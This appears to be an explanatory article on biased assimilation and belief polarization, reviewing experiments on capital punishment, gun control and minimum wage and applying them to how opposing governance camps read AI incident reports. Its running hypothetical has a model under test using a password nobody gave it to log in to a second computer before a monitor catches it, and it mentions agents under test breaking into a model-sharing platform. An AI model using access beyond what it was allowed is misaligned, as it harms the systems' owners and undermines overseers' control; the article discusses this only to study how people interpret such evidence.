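# Biased assimilation and belief polarization in interpreting AI risk evidence

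## What are biased assimilation and belief polarization, and why do they matter for AI incidents?

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's existing view and weaker when it does not. Belief polarization occurs when two people or groups see the same evidence and their views move further apart. The term does not cover mere disagreement or mutual dislike. Psychologists and political scientists have studied both since the 1970s, mostly using disputes such as those over capital punishment and gun control. Artificial intelligence now raises the same problem because well-informed people disagree sharply about how dangerous it is and whether governments should accept binding international limits on it. Much of the new evidence reaches them as incident reports.

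In a hypothetical case, a company announces that a model under test found a password nobody had given it and used it to log in to a second computer. A monitoring program flagged the connection, staff ended the test within minutes, and no outsider lost any data. Two equally well-informed security researchers read the announcement and accept every fact in it. One becomes more worried, reasoning that nobody asked the model to do this and that its successors will be better at it, while the other becomes slightly less worried because the monitoring worked and the fix took an afternoon.

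### Judging evidence and changing one's mind

The usual description of biased assimilation comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who reported an experiment on capital punishment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They wrote that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence "at face value" and save their criticism for disconfirming evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge found the same tendency in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments that supported their views as stronger and argued against contrary ones. When free to choose what to read, they also sought out sources that agreed with them.

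Biased assimilation also affects how people judge the source of evidence. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), an article in *Political Psychology*, applies the term to how people evaluate both experts and their knowledge, and treats the effect as well established. The source of evidence about an AI incident is often the company that built the system, and readers may already have opinions about that company.

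Motivated reasoning is one proposed explanation for biased assimilation. On this theory, the wish to reach a certain conclusion steers a person's thinking, along with the wish to be accurate. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book on how people respond to arguments, the political scientist Coppock (2021) sums up the theory as "heads I'm righter, tails you're wronger". Biased assimilation alone does not prove motivated reasoning. Someone who has watched a hundred monitored tests end harmlessly has an ordinary reason to doubt the next alarming report, even with no stake in the answer. An observer can see that someone has a low opinion of the report, but can much less easily tell whether a wish lies behind it.

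The theory's most dramatic prediction is the backfire effect, also called backlash, in which evidence against a belief makes its holder believe it more strongly. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, set out a definite test. Researchers show evidence for a policy to a random half of its opponents and show the other half nothing. If those who saw the evidence end up liking the policy less, on average, than those who didn't, the evidence backfired for at least some of them. Researchers can also ask people how far their views have moved, which measures self-reported change, or record their views before and after and compare the two, which measures change directly. These methods do not always give the same result, and much of the dispute over the 1979 experiment concerns the difference between them.

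### Four possible outcomes

Two more terms make it possible to put numbers on all this. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, joins them:

*odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence*

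*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses this rule to sort the ways two people can respond to the same piece of evidence. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. In this example, the claim is that AI systems will soon pose a serious danger. Reader A starts at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and Reader B starts at 20%, or 1 to 4. If A thinks the password incident is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, A's odds double to 14 to 3, or 82%. The other figures in the table come from the same calculation.

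| Outcome | Likelihood ratio for A and for B | Reader A | Reader B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | ½ and 2 | 70% → 54% | 20% → 33% | 50 → 21 |
| Parallel updating | 2 and 2 | 70% → 82% | 20% → 33% | 50 → 49 |
| No movement | 1 and 1 | 70% → 70% | 20% → 20% | 50 → 50 |
| Belief polarization | 2 and ½ | 70% → 82% | 20% → 11% | 50 → 71 |

The two readers might converge if an unusually full account of the incident reassures A about the monitor and unsettles B about the model. In parallel updating, both readers move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they still disagree about as much as before, although both have learned something. The shift can still matter politically. If B would back a treaty at anything above 30%, B now backs one, even though the gap has hardly changed.

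Real results seldom fit neatly into one row of the table. In Coppock's opening example, an experiment he ran with two colleagues, 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals either read a newspaper article by a Republican senator arguing for a flat income tax or read nothing. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support among the online workers by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Among the professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the 0.29 could be due to chance. If Republicans favored the idea more to begin with, as one would expect, the article left the parties slightly further apart. Coppock still counts this as parallel movement, which is reasonable because both parties moved toward the senator's position. Jern and colleagues use "parallel" more loosely, for any two movements in the same direction. People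 who worry that evidence worsens disagreement have in mind the bottom row of the table, where the two sides move in opposite directions.

Suppose both readers grade the company's announcement out of ten, and A gives it eight while B gives it three. That is biased assimilation, and it is compatible with every row. B may find the announcement thin and self-serving but still move up from 20% because it mentions a stolen password. The low grade makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. Both readers may also keep their estimates unchanged because they expected something similar. A may admire the passage on the model's misbehaviour and dislike the passage on the monitor, but still come down a few points because of the monitor. Coppock criticizes much of the earlier theory for mistaking people's feelings about a message for its effect on their opinions.

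So three claims that are often made together need separate evidence: that people judge evidence by their prior views, that they fail to update on it, and that their views move further apart. An experiment can show that people judge evidence by their prior views without showing whether those views changed.

### The governance camps

People who argue about AI incidents are usually also arguing about what governments should do. We use "governance camp" to mean a loose group of people who share a view on whether advanced AI needs binding international limits.

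Supporters of limits worry that developers are building systems they will not be able to control, and that competition will keep any one company or country from stopping alone. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants to ban superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The lawyers Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts are urgently needed, given the warnings from technology companies' own leaders. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on American legislation for a permanent ban. Aguirre (2026) took a milder position in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaigning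 Future of Life Institute. He welcomed talk of pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions to follow.

Opponents fear that rules written now may target the wrong problems, that a body strong enough to police AI everywhere would hold a great deal of power, that heavy compliance costs could entrench the largest companies, and that limits could close off open research or make a country lose its lead. Few opponents hold all of these fears at once. The most prominent opponent is the United States government. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while promising to lead "safely and responsibly", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that nothing justified a pause or new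 structures of global governance, and that countries should make their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. The American official Jacob Helberg also makes a positive case, asking governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies.

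Critics who put present harms first focus on AI's biased decisions, poor treatment of workers, environmental damage and the growing power of a few firms. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some researchers who worked on AI's harms objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected actual ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to different estimates of how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. People who worry about loss of control think uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible if development continues, while these critics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values, with the critics giving more weight to people who already bear the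 heaviest burdens.

The groups overlap. Bristow and colleagues note that people in both of the communities they describe do not trust the companies to act responsibly and support many of the same policies. They also list many people who fit neither community, including security professionals, open-source developers and much of the world outside the rich countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 wanted both shared computing power for poorer countries and an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control, goals that are not confined to a single camp.

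People's views on the danger of AI also don't determine their views on treaties. Someone can think the danger is grave and still judge a treaty unenforceable. Someone can also want a treaty for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials called for talks on a legally binding instrument covering such weapons. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's. But national interest also shapes these positions, so it would be rash to conclude that Chinese officials are more frightened of AI. An incident could therefore change many people's minds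 about the danger without changing their views on treaties.

### Why AI incidents are ambiguous

An ambiguous incident is an event involving an AI system that informed people can read as a sign either that the danger is serious or that it is small or manageable. The password case is ambiguous chiefly because nothing terrible happened. We would expect models to attempt such things if AI is dangerous, and staff to catch them if the danger is manageable, so an attempt that staff caught fits both views. Its likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, and a modest difference in assumptions can move it above or below 1. Suppose A gives such an event a probability of 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.3 if it is manageable. B thinks a dangerous system would have slipped past the monitor, and reverses the numbers. Their ratios are then 2 and ½, as in the bottom row of the table. Some incidents end worse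 (in July 2026 AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models), but in most of them somebody prevents the worst outcome.

The developer is often the main source of information about an incident, because the logs are on its computers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked at the Barbados summit for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which suggests that outsiders cannot already see them. Dependence on the developer gives every reader a reason to discount its account in the direction that suits their existing views. A worried reader suspects the company of playing the incident down. A sceptic can suspect it of exaggerating, since, as Bristow and colleagues point out, talk of existential risk makes a company's technology sound powerful and attracts investment. A critic concerned with present harms may see a distraction from questions about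 copyright or surveillance. All three suspicions are plausible, and the company's own announcement can do little to dispel them.

Even a complete and trustworthy account might not help much, because the larger dispute is about systems that do not exist yet. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, forecasts and claims about cause and effect made up about two-thirds of the basic disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 19%, half of what their share of the arguments would predict. One podcast's guests do not represent the whole debate, and the arguments people make on air may not be the reasons for their beliefs. Still, the pair the paper examines most closely fits the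 pattern. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how gradually more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and even a thorough report on one stolen password is only indirect evidence on those questions.

Calls to act before "another warning shot" raise the question of what a warning shot would do. If opposed readers shift their views in the same direction by similar amounts, an incident can build support for limits even though the camps stay as far apart as before. If they polarize, the incident makes each side more confident and agreement harder. Do ambiguous AI incidents predictably harden the positions people already hold? What kinds of evidence or procedure bring opposed readers closer? One candidate is adversarial collaboration, in which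 people who disagree design a study together and agree on the tests in advance. They usually look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute.

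## What did the capital punishment experiment find?

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed a class of 151 Stanford University undergraduates, asking whether they favored capital punishment, whether they believed it deterred murder, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then selected 48 students with firm, consistent views for the experiment. Half favored the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Both groups thought the research supported their view.

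Choosing participants this way suited the hypothesis, which concerned people with strong opinions. The researchers expected each side to accept the findings that supported its view and criticize the rest. If so, proponents and opponents who read the same mixed findings would end up further apart than they began.

### Two invented studies

Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One concluded that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in states with and without capital punishment, while the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted it. MacCoun (1998) explains in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that the researchers swapped the methods for half of the students, so each method supported deterrence for some readers and undermined it for others. Without the swap,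 proponents might have preferred the pro-deterrence study simply because it used the better method.

Guess and Coppock later adapted these materials for their own experiment, and their version gives a good idea of what the students read. In one of the studies, researchers compare ten pairs of neighboring states in which only one state has the death penalty. In eight pairs, the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate, so the researchers conclude that the death penalty does not deter murder. Critics object that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers reply that they have repeated the work with different states and found the same pattern in seven pairs out of ten. A determined reader could still find plenty to criticize. Some of the differences in murder rate are tiny (in one pair, 2.8 murders per 100,000 people against 2.7), and a state may keep the death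 penalty because it has a lot of murders.

The students read about each study in two stages. They first read a card that gave only the study's result, then rated how much their attitude to capital punishment and their belief in deterrence had changed, on scales from −8 to 8. They then read a second card, which described the method, the criticisms and the rebuttals, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, again from −8 to 8. Finally, they wrote short essays explaining their answers and rated the change in their views a second time. They repeated these steps with the other study. Some students read the pro-deterrence study first, and others started with the anti-deterrence study.

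### How the students judged the studies

Proponents of the death penalty rated how well each study was done at an average of 1.5 for the pro-deterrence study and −1.6 for the anti-deterrence study, a difference of 3.1 points. Opponents gave the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the anti-deterrence study −0.3, a difference of 1.8 points in the opposite direction. Ratings of how convincing the studies were differed by 3.2 points among proponents and 2.2 among opponents. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. Opponents rated even the study that agreed with them slightly below the middle of the scale for quality.

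The students' written comments show how this worked. MacCoun quotes a proponent who saw the comparison between states support deterrence and praised it for using "a carefully selected group of states". Another proponent, who saw the same design produce the opposite result, complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". No student graded the same method under both results, so neither proponent was being inconsistent, and the bias shows up only when the groups are compared.

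This part of the experiment is reliable, and Guess and Coppock reproduced it almost exactly with online participants in 2014. They also point out that "assimilation" is too strong a word for this result, since the ratings show only what students thought of the evidence.

### How far the students said they had moved

The experiment measured changes of view through the students' own reports. In the table below, positive numbers mean a move toward supporting capital punishment or believing that it deters murder, and negative numbers mean a move away.

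| What the students had read | Attitude: proponents | Attitude: opponents | Belief in deterrence: proponents | Belief in deterrence: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-deterrence study, result only | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Anti-deterrence study, result only | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
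| Both studies, with details and criticisms | 1.5 | −1.7 | 1.4 | −1.8 |

The experiment is famous for the result in the bottom row, which, taken at face value, is belief polarization. After reading both studies in full, proponents reported moving 1.5 points toward capital punishment, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points against it. Their beliefs about deterrence moved apart in the same way.

Most retellings leave out the top two rows of the table, which show how attitudes changed when students had seen only a bare result. Both groups shifted in the direction of the result they had just read. Committed opponents of the death penalty reported becoming slightly more favorable to it after reading that a study had found a deterrent effect. Proponents became less favorable after reading the contrary result, by nearly as much as opponents did after reading the same result. After the pro-deterrence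 result, proponents moved about three times as far as opponents. The changes after the two bare results add up to 0.6 for proponents and −0.5 for opponents, so there was already a small split.

That changed after participants read the second card, which gave the details and criticisms of each study. Proponents had reported a change of −0.7 after seeing only the anti-deterrence result, but they now reported +0.7. Opponents went from 0.4 to −0.9 on the pro-deterrence study. For studies that supported participants' existing views, the changes either shrank or stayed about the same. By this stage a study's result made almost no difference, as proponents reported moving toward capital punishment by 0.8 points after the pro-deterrence study and 0.7 after the anti-deterrence study.

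Discounting a contrary study does not explain why a student would end up *more* convinced of the original view. A student who decides that the study is worthless has a reason to ignore it, but ignoring it would leave the student's view unchanged. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio would be 1. Perhaps some students took a weak study as a sign that the other side had nothing better. Others may have reminded themselves of their old reasons while looking for objections. The students' answers may also have expressed which side they were on as much as how much their views had changed.

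If people responded to AI incidents in the same way, a one-line headline about a model using a stolen password might push worried and unworried readers slightly in the same direction, and the technical report would then give them details to disagree about. An experiment with 48 students is weak evidence for that prediction. The students also received the details of the studies together with criticisms and rebuttals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a plain account of the methods would have had the same effect.

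### Do people examine unwelcome evidence harder?

Lord and colleagues proposed that the split arose because people did not scrutinize evidence for and against their views equally. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly distinguishes this from dogmatism. A dogmatist who is sure that the death penalty deters murder could reason that any contrary evidence must be misleading, and stop reading. Kelly argues that people in these experiments typically pay *more* attention to the evidence they dislike. The longer someone looks for a flaw, the more likely they are to find one if it is there. Someone who searches hard on only one side may therefore find real flaws but still form a lopsided view of the evidence.

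In an earlier experiment, published in 1977, Mahoney sent behavior modification experts versions of a research manuscript with the same method but different results. According to MacCoun, the experts liked the method better when the results supported their own approach. The manuscript also contained an accidental typing mistake that affected the technical content, and reviewers were significantly more likely to notice it when they disliked the results.

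The 1979 experiment was not well suited to testing this explanation because the researchers gave the students ready-made criticisms, while people in ordinary arguments have to come up with their own. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith suggested that the cards might have prompted objections the students would not have thought of themselves. So they ran two experiments that left people to find their own objections.

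They hypothesized that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fit those beliefs, the reader would give it little further thought. If it conflicted with them, the reader would deliberately search memory for something to use against it. Because that search takes time, they predicted that people would spend longer on arguments they disagreed with and have more thoughts in response, mostly objections.

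A rival explanation is that people on each side simply know more facts that favor their side, so most of what comes to mind favors it whatever they read. If so, arguments for and against their view should bring up about the same number of thoughts. More thoughts after opposing arguments would point to a deliberate search.

In the first experiment, 54 University of Michigan students read short arguments on seven issues, including the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. They had stated their views on these issues four to six weeks earlier. For each issue they read one argument on each side, and each argument consisted of one reason and a conclusion. For example, the reason for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the reason for keeping it was that an executed person can never commit another crime. The students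 were instructed to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the reason and to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion. A computer timed their reading, which took about 12 seconds per argument on average. Afterward they had three minutes per issue to list whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions.

On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated arguments against their views about half as strong as arguments supporting them, despite the instructions. On the same five issues, they spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments and raised more objections to them, according to judges who did not know which side each student was on. The evidence that opposing arguments prompted more thoughts overall was weaker. The difference was statistically significant on only three issues, though it was in the predicted direction on two more.

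The predictions failed on two issues, the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew less about these issues and felt less need to defend their views. That is reasonable, and the students had reported relatively little knowledge of both, but Edwards and Smith offered this explanation after seeing the results. The students also listed their thoughts after rating the arguments, so some of the objections may be justifications for ratings they had already given. The reading times do not have this problem, but people may read familiar arguments faster and may be more familiar with arguments for their own side. Although the experimenters chose arguments that both sides would probably know, they did not measure familiarity. The reading times and the objections together are stronger evidence than either is alone.

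In the second experiment, Edwards and Smith tried to separate knowledge from feeling. They gave students at Brown University a factual test on the death penalty and kept only those with middling scores. The 85 who took part read the argument about executing innocent people. Supporters of the death penalty, whose view the argument challenged, listed an average of 4.02 objections, while opponents listed 1.11. Supporters who felt strongly about the issue raised more objections than equally firm supporters who did not, and judged the argument more harshly. They also reworded the same objection more often, even though the instructions had asked for distinct thoughts. So a long list of objections doesn't necessarily mean that a critic is well informed, since it may be one objection repeated by someone who feels strongly.

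Together, the experiments give good evidence that people work harder to refute arguments they dislike, at least on familiar and heated issues. They don't establish why people do this. Edwards and Smith say their account is compatible with several motives, including wanting to be accurate and wanting to protect one's self-esteem.

Neither experiment measured whether anyone changed their mind, but Edwards and Smith describe the polarization of 1979 as "a logical consequence" of the way the students judged the evidence. It doesn't follow logically, because someone who judges a study harshly can still move a little in its direction, as opponents of the death penalty did when they saw only the bare result. Unequal scrutiny alone can explain why two readers move by different amounts, but not why they move in opposite directions.

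### What the authors concluded

According to MacCoun, the "sin" that Lord and colleagues found in their students was using their beliefs to grade the studies and then using the grades to strengthen those beliefs. They did not think the main mistake was being suspicious of contrary evidence, which can be sensible. A chemist who hears that someone has turned lead into gold with kitchen equipment is right to assume that something went wrong with the measurement. But the chemist would be making the students' mistake if he then treated the rejected report as further evidence that the feat is impossible. In 1984, Lord and other colleagues tested a remedy, asking people to consider the opposite.

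Lord and colleagues also drew a broader conclusion about public disputes, warning that giving the same body of evidence to opposing factions might bring "not a narrowing of disagreement but rather an increase in polarization". This warning caught on because it contradicts our natural expectation that people who share more and more evidence will come closer together, even if they never fully agree. Kelly connects that expectation with an old Enlightenment hope that much disagreement about policy rests on ignorance of the facts, so better social science, widely shared, should reduce it. On the popular reading, the 1979 experiment suggested that more studies could increase disagreement.

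The experiment was also easy to copy, since researchers needed only a divisive subject, two made-up studies and some rating scales. In 1998 MacCoun listed nine works that repeated or extended it. In one of them, Koehler led participants to form beliefs about two fictitious issues and found that they preferred studies that agreed with those beliefs. So the preference does not depend on years of personal commitment. Koehler also found it among professionals on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, which suggests that it is not limited to amateurs.

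These extensions mostly strengthened the finding about judgment, but the polarization finding became better known. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) notes that the 1979 paper was widely cited as showing that mixed evidence polarizes attitudes. Kelly called this polarization "empirically well-confirmed" and based a philosophical argument on it. Writers who cited the paper this way often made claims about people in general, but the researchers had studied about a third of one class, students they picked because their views were firm.

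Later critics objected to the use of self-reported change instead of a direct measure, and to the lack of a control group. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) examined whether the choice of measure affects the result, while Guess and Coppock focused on the missing control group. The researchers varied the order of the studies and which method went with which finding, but all 48 students read one study on each side. No group read two studies supporting the same side, or no studies at all.

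## Does mixed evidence usually push people further apart?

Experiments since 1979 suggest that mixed evidence usually doesn't push people further apart. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment that year, students read two studies on capital punishment and then estimated how far their views had moved, rather than stating their views again. When later researchers measured views directly, most of the polarization disappeared.

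### Asking people how far they moved

Miller and colleagues ran four studies using essays on capital punishment and affirmative action, in which they asked participants how their views had changed and also compared their views before and after reading. Participants showed substantial biased assimilation on both issues, but they reported that their views had polarized only on capital punishment, especially if those views were extreme to begin with. However, the before-and-after comparison for capital punishment showed no polarization.

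The researchers also tested whether reported changes in attitude showed up in the essays people went on to write. People who said they had become more extreme did not write unusually strong essays, though those who said they had become more moderate did write relatively weak ones.

Coppock's doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), lists seven published replications of the 1979 design, on subjects including homosexuality and climate change. All seven found biased assimilation. All five that asked people to report how their own views had changed found polarization on at least one issue, but none of the five that compared people's views before and after they saw the evidence found any.

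Kuhn and Lao suspected that participants report changes that didn't happen because being asked about change makes them feel they ought to report some. Perhaps the easiest change to report is one toward the side a person is already on. Lee Ross, one of the 1979 experimenters, has defended self-reports because they may capture a person's own sense of what the evidence did. That is reasonable to study, but it is not the same as a change of view. Asking AI researchers whether a recent incident made them more worried also relies on self-reported change.

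The direct measure could hide real polarization in two ways. Researchers pick participants for their extreme answers, and some of those people will have answered more extremely than usual that day. When they answer again, they drift back toward the middle even if they have learned nothing (regression to the mean). Also, someone who has already chosen 1 on a 7-point scale can't go any lower, even if their view has become more extreme.

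*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) distinguishes genuine polarization, in which people move from a moderate view to an extreme one, from a move from neutral to moderate. People who start out neutral may just be working out what they think. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarization occurred but was infrequent, and their data suggested that it came from thinking about the topic rather than from the new evidence.

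There was already some support for that idea. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues had shown that people's attitudes toward something become more extreme when they simply think about it for a while. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that this happens because people silently repeat their attitudes while they think, although they admitted that they had no direct evidence. The 1979 students had plenty of opportunity to repeat their attitudes, since by Coppock's count they gave their views on capital punishment five times and wrote an essay as well.

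### Why a control group matters

If thinking, writing and answering questions can all move people, then a change during an experiment need not come from the evidence. Researchers need a second group that does everything except read it:

*Evidence group: first survey → questions and essay → evidence → second survey*

*Control group: first survey → questions and essay → second survey*

Suppose opponents of the death penalty begin at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale of support, read a study in its favor, and finish at 2.3. Whether the study backfired depends on what happens in a control group that didn't read it. If the control group falls from 2.5 to 2.0, then thinking about the death penalty lowered support by 0.5 and the study raised it by 0.3. If the control group instead finishes at 2.6, the study lowered support by 0.3. The evidence group's results are the same in both cases, so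 they can't show the study's effect on their own. When researchers assign people to the two groups at random, regression to the mean affects both about equally and cancels out in the comparison.

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure exactly as part of a larger experiment, with 50 proponents and 68 opponents of capital punishment. After reading both studies in full, proponents reported moving 2.58 points toward the death penalty and opponents 3.06 points against it, on the original scale from −8 to 8. The split was wider than in 1979. But Coppock also compared the same people's answers before and after on a seven-point scale, and the average rose by only 0.04 for proponents and 0.06 for opponents. Belief in deterrence fell by 0.22 among proponents and rose by 0.62 among opponents, bringing the two groups closer together.

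Coppock notes that regression to the mean could explain the whole convergence, so we can't conclude that the mixed evidence brought them together. The opponents also started at 1.81 on the attitude scale, which left them little room to become more opposed.

The replication differed from the original in one respect. In 1979, students who had seen only a bare result against their view said they had moved slightly toward it. In 2014, online participants said they had moved slightly away from it, by 0.22 points among proponents and 0.44 among opponents. So the early sign that both sides respond alike to a bare result did not replicate, at least in self-reports.

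### Three experiments with random assignment

To isolate the effect of the evidence, Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments in which they randomly assigned what each person saw. They recorded everyone's views in an earlier survey and analyzed supporters and opponents separately.

The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. A third of them saw charts from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults, a third saw charts showing the reverse, and a third saw no charts.

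In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 online workers watched two short videos. Some saw two in favor of raising the wage, some saw two against, and some saw one of each. A placebo group watched videos about what state wage laws require.

The capital punishment experiment gave 686 online workers reports adapted from the 1979 materials. Each person read two reports, each of which supported deterrence, contradicted it or reached no conclusion. The experiment included all six possible combinations. Every group read reports, so the people who read two inconclusive ones are the nearest thing to a control group.

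The table gives the main estimates. Positive numbers mean movement toward supporting the policy or believing in deterrence. The gun control figures compare people who saw charts with people who saw none. The minimum wage figures compare people who saw two videos on the same side with people who saw one on each side. The capital punishment figures show the effect of each additional report. A dagger marks estimates that would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the evidence had no effect.

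| Outcome | Evidence in favor: supporters | Evidence in favor: opponents | Evidence against: supporters | Evidence against: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of gun policy views | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Backing for stricter gun laws (percentage points) | 1 | 2 | −7† | −3 |
| Preferred minimum wage (dollars) | 1.40† | 0.60 | −1.70† | −0.70† |
| Support for raising the minimum wage (1 to 7) | 0.35† | 0.77† | −0.48† | −0.13 |
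| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.33† | −0.04 |
| Belief that it reduces crime (1 to 7) | 0.12 | 0.31† | −0.36† | −0.20† |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 are in the direction of the evidence. The exception, 0.04 on the gun policy index for gun control supporters who saw evidence against it, is too small to be meaningful. The gun charts barely changed anyone's score on that index. They reduced supporters' backing for stricter laws, but Guess and Coppock had not planned that analysis in advance. Also, 93% of supporters who saw no chart still backed stricter laws, so the figure had much more room to fall than to rise.

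The two sides did not always move by similar amounts. Two videos in favor of a higher minimum wage raised the minimum wage that supporters wanted by $1.40 and the one that opponents wanted by 60 cents, which widened the gap by 80 cents. On whether to raise the wage at all, the same videos moved opponents more than supporters. In the capital punishment experiment, replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favor would move each side's belief in deterrence by about one point, but it would move support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among proponents and only 0.23 among opponents.

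The capital punishment experiment also allows a direct test of mixed evidence. People who read one report on each side believed more strongly in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive reports, by roughly 0.3 points in both camps (for proponents, the difference could be due to chance). Support for the death penalty differed by less, again in the same direction for both camps. The 1979 paper predicted that mixed evidence would instead move the two camps in opposite directions.

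One result from the minimum wage experiment is possible evidence of polarization. People who watched the older presenter from each side gave more varied answers than the placebo group, with a standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.64 on the seven-point question. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Polarization would spread answers out, but so would videos that moved everyone in the same direction and some people further than others. The other three mixed pairs spread answers less, and the placebo group had only 93 people.

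These are averages, so they could hide a few people who moved against the evidence. Guess and Coppock looked for such people in the subgroups where theory predicts them, such as strong partisans and people with extreme views. The only hint came from people who considered gun control *unimportant*, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight errors in the published article, none of which changes a conclusion. Most are wrong participant counts or small mistakes in the capital punishment estimates.

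### What became of the backfire effect

The backfire effect got its name from experiments that Nyhan and Reifler published in 2010. They showed people mock news articles that corrected false claims, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The corrections strengthened the false belief among some committed readers. Wood and Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect (recounted in Velez and Liu, *Confronting Core Issues*, 2024). A 2020 review left open whether backfire is hard to produce in groups, occurs only with particular people and topics, or doesn't exist.

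Backfire effects were hardest to dismiss in vaccine research. Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a myth about vaccines made the most distrustful people less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 experiment on flu vaccine found the same thing. A later attempt to replicate the flu result failed. Coppock reanalyzed the 2014 data and found that the correction had also made the same distrustful people less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, so they had accepted the correction even though it made them less willing to vaccinate.

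Defenders of the theory can reply that most people don't care enough about the minimum wage to defend their views on it. Velez and Liu designed five experiments to address this objection. They asked each participant to name an issue they cared about deeply, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments about that issue. In the first experiment, participants rated their certainty at 97 out of 100 on average before they read anything.

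Even so, mixed arguments did not make them more extreme than supportive arguments did. Some became slightly less certain, including people the researchers had encouraged to consider the arguments in light of their existing beliefs. Certainty was already at 97, which left almost no room for an increase, so the lack of one proves little. The occasional decreases are harder to dismiss. In the third experiment, a passionate but civil paragraph against a person's view weakened that view by about half a point on a seven-point scale, compared with an unrelated text.

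In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack people's statements directly. Someone who wanted free public college might read that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". These attacks made participants more extreme and more willing to defend their position in public, by about 0.2 points on each scale. Velez and Liu had also changed the scales to leave more room at the top, so this experiment alone could not show whether the tone or the scales mattered. The fifth experiment therefore used the new scales with both civil and hostile arguments. Hostile arguments again made people more extreme, but no more willing to defend their views. Civil arguments did not make people more extreme and made them less willing to defend their views.

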